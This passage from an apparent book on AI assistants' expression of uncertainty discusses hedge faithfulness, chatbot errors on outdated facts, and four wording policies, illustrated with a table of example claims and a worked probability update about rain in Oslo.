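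Suppose a model states without hedging that a minor French officer died in 1832, but only 60 of 100 repeated answers agree. The statement's decisiveness is 1 and the agreement is 0.6, a gap of 0.4, so its faithfulness is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. If the model had written "He probably died in 1832" and readers had rated the decisiveness of that phrase at 0.65, its faithfulness would be 0.95. Neither score depends on when he actually died. Yona and colleagues found that the models of the time usually gave decisive answers even when their repeated answers disagreed.

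Gabrielle Kaili-May Liu and colleagues tested a wider range of models and tasks in 2025, and most models still did badly. Simply asking them to express uncertainty helped only slightly. Some methods for improving calibration made hedges less faithful, which is possible because calibration compares confidence with the facts rather than with the model's own uncertainty. Instructions modelled on how people reflect on their own thinking improved faithfulness by up to 61%.

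A model could also use hedges in its own way and still be informative. If its answers with "I think" were right 80% of the time on every subject, users could learn what the phrase meant. In 2025, Jiayu Liu and colleagues measured how often a model was right when it used each phrase. These rates were fairly stable across similar questions but changed for different kinds of questions. Someone who learned what "I think" meant by asking an assistant about films could be badly wrong about what it means in an answer about medicine.

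Hedges also differ in whether they tell the reader anything about the evidence. *Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) distinguishes markers that tie a claim to identifiable evidence from "performed hesitancy", which only sounds uncertain. "Some studies suggest that sleep deprivation may impair…" is the first kind because it mentions studies and limits the claim. Calling a question complex sounds modest but gives the reader nothing to check. The distinction is useful, but Bakhshi's first group is broad enough to include bare words such as "may", and a reader cannot look up "some studies" either.

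Bakhshi compared 75 essays by human experts, 75 by other people and 75 by four models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Performed hesitancy was about twice as common in the models' essays as in the human ones. Some of the difference may come from the instructions, because the models were told to engage honestly with uncertainty, while the people wrote for magazines and websites without that request. Writing an essay is also a different task from answering a question about Napoleon or the weather, so the result is only weak evidence of what assistants do in conversation.

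### When the facts have changed

Hedging that faithfully reflects a model's internal uncertainty is not enough for claims about recent events, because the model can give the same outdated answer every time and so have no uncertainty to express.

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact looked for mistakes of this kind in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. Its staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks, and scored repeated answers to 22 questions by hand. They checked whether the answers were accurate, current and consistent, and whether the chatbots communicated uncertainty, cited good sources and treated civic questions fairly.

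Many of the answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehoods behind some of the more sensitive questions. But the chatbots sometimes gave old figures or described old policies as current. Several described rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere, and they attributed claims to sources inconsistently. These mistakes could affect someone claiming a benefit or checking what identification they need to vote.

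In August, Full Fact (2026) reported that several models gave misinformation about fake content and false claims circulating online, both before and after the charity published articles about those claims. Publishing a correction therefore did not ensure that a chatbot would use it. An assistant can reduce the harm by dating its information, because a user who reads "as of March" can judge whether something is likely to have changed.

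### Four policies for wording

The user who objected to "I know" would prefer that assistants never say it. The best argument for this policy is that an assistant cannot detect a Gettier case or a change since its training cutoff, so it will sometimes say "I know" in good faith when it doesn't. But people cannot detect these problems either, and nobody asks them to give up the word. The policy also doesn't cover claims made without "I know". If an assistant without a weather report says "It's raining in Oslo", it misleads the user about as much as it would by adding "I know".

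An assistant might also follow the policy by saying "I believe" before every claim. Suppose, again with made-up figures, that it gives 100 answers, of which 80 have a 98% chance of being right and 20 have a 60% chance. On average, 1.6 of the first group and 8 of the second will be wrong. If the assistant hedges only the 20 weaker answers, a user who checks those will find 8 of the 9.6 mistakes. If it hedges everything, the user has to choose answers at random and will find about 2 mistakes in 20 checks. Finding 8 would take about 83 checks. Most users would probably stop long before that, so the hedges would not protect them.

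Developers recognise that excessive hedging is a problem. OpenAI said its March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant reduced both unnecessary caveats and "overly declarative phrasing". A model can have both faults if it hedges its firm answers and states its guesses flatly.

Assistants could instead use "know" as people do. Users already understand the word, including that it can require stronger evidence when more is at stake. If someone asks "Do you know where Napoleon died?", an assistant that answers "No, I only have beliefs about it" will send them to look elsewhere for something it could have told them. But "I know" can increase trust without adding evidence. In the survey by Fischer and colleagues, more than half of participants credited a confident man with knowledge even when his claims were false. People also learn to discount a colleague who says "I know" too often, but a user may be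 talking to the assistant for the first time and have no track record to judge it by.

Stating a probability avoids the vagueness of words. In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". One of them, Sherman Kent, later asked the colleagues who had agreed on this phrase what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Having to agree on a number would have exposed their disagreement. Language models can learn to state probabilities. In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (2022), GPT-3 was trained to give confidence levels such as "90% confidence". These were well calibrated, and they remained moderately calibrated when the questions changed.

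The probability a model gives can depend on how someone obtains it, as it did for Qwen3.8-27B, and "87%" sounds more precise than most models' estimates are. A probability also leaves out where the confidence came from, so "99.9%" would look the same for the claim that a lottery ticket lost as for the result of a vote reported in a newspaper.

The remaining policy is for the assistant to state its source and word the claim to show how confident it is. Users can then check the source and judge whether it is out of date. A traveller who is told in September that "the timetable from June has a train at 9:40" can see why the answer might be wrong. They couldn't see that from "I believe there's a train at 9:40" or "85%".

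This policy works only if the assistant identifies its source correctly. A model that learned a date in training may attribute it to a brochure the user has just uploaded, or cite a page of Bertrand's diary that doesn't exist. Naming a source can also make a poor answer seem reliable, as the Paraguay example shows. It also makes answers longer, and participants in Steyvers's experiment trusted longer explanations more, even when they were no more accurate.

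Even so, stating the source is the best default for unobserved claims, provided that the assistant leaves it out when it would make no difference to the user. For example, a user doesn't need a reference for Napoleon's death during a quiz. The assistant can add a probability when the user has to weigh a risk, and it can use "know" only when the question does. If it cannot identify a source, it can say that it is answering from memory, or make a less precise claim. An assistant that is unsure whether the officer died in 1832 can often say the 1830s instead, which is less useful but much more likely to be true.

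### The five claims in words

The table shows how this default applies to the five example claims, using the evidence described in earlier chapters. For claim B, the assistant has no weather report.

| Claim | Source | Support | Overclaims | Underclaims | Fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (A) Napoleon died on Saint Helena in 1821 | Training text that goes back to several independent witnesses | Very strong | "I know this from Bertrand's diary." | "I believe he may have died there, but I can't be sure." | "Napoleon died on Saint Helena in 1821." |
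| (B) It is raining in Oslo now | General information about the climate | Weak, with a credence of 0.1 | "It's raining in Oslo." | "There's no way to find out." | "I don't have a current weather report for Oslo. A local forecast or radar map will show you." |
| (C) The user is upset | The wording of one message | Moderate, with a credence of 0.53 | "You're angry." | "I can't tell anything from your message." | "You've asked three times without an answer. I'll start with the refund." |
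| (D) The ticket has lost | The number of tickets | Near certainty from the odds, but nothing about this ticket | "Your ticket lost." | "It could go either way." | "It has almost certainly lost, since only one ticket in a million wins, but keep it until they announce the number." |
| (E) "I added 36 and 59 by carrying the one" | Text about how people add | None for what happened inside the model | "I carried the one." | "I can't say whether 95 is right." | "It's 95. You can check it by carrying the one, but I can't tell whether I worked it out that way." |

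The assistant should state A without "I" and without hedging, because A is not a claim about the assistant's beliefs and the evidence supports saying it flatly. If the user asks how the assistant can say this without having been there, it can explain that several people who were with Napoleon left accounts and that it learned the date from texts based on them.

The wording for C leaves out the user's mood. At 53%, the assistant would be wrong nearly half the time if it called the user upset, and someone who isn't upset may resent being told they are. The user says they have asked three times and is in a good position to know, so the assistant can respond to that whatever they feel. If the user writes "I'm furious", the assistant can take their word for it and acknowledge the anger.

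Both faulty versions of E confuse the answer with the method. Anyone can check that the sum is 95, so the assistant has excellent grounds for saying so. It has no grounds for describing how the network found the sum, but that is no reason to hedge the answer.

### Rain in Oslo after a weather report

Once the assistant has read a weather tool, the sentence that overclaimed in the table becomes nearly right. With the invented figures used earlier for the gauge, a fresh reading of rain raises the credence from 0.1 to about 0.91. The assistant can now say:

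"It's raining in Oslo, according to a weather station reading from two minutes ago."

Under the milder scores suggested above for OpenAI's ranking, 0.91 is just below the 0.93 needed for a flat answer, so a brief mention of the station is about enough qualification. "I can see it's raining" would overclaim because it suggests that the assistant is looking at the rain, and "I think it might be raining" would express more doubt than the reading warrants. If the reading is three hours old, the assistant should use the past tense: "It was raining in Oslo at nine this morning, but I don't have anything more recent."

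The user may also disagree with the tool. Suppose the station reports no rain and the user writes, "I'm in Oslo and it's pouring." The odds of rain start at 1 to 9. In the earlier figures, the user's message is 900 times as likely if it is raining, and the gauge's reading is about 0.05 times as likely, since it misses 5% of rainy moments and correctly reports 99% of dry ones. If the two make mistakes independently, the odds become

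(1/9) × 900 × (0.05/0.99) ≈ 5 to 1,

a credence of about 0.83. The assistant should therefore side with the user but can mention the conflict: "The station reported no rain two minutes ago, but it may have missed your shower, so go by what you can see."

How much the user needs to know about the basis for a claim depends on what they plan to do. "It's raining" is enough for someone choosing a coat, but a roofer about to uncover a house also needs to know which weather station the reading came from, how old it is, and that the weather at the house may be different.
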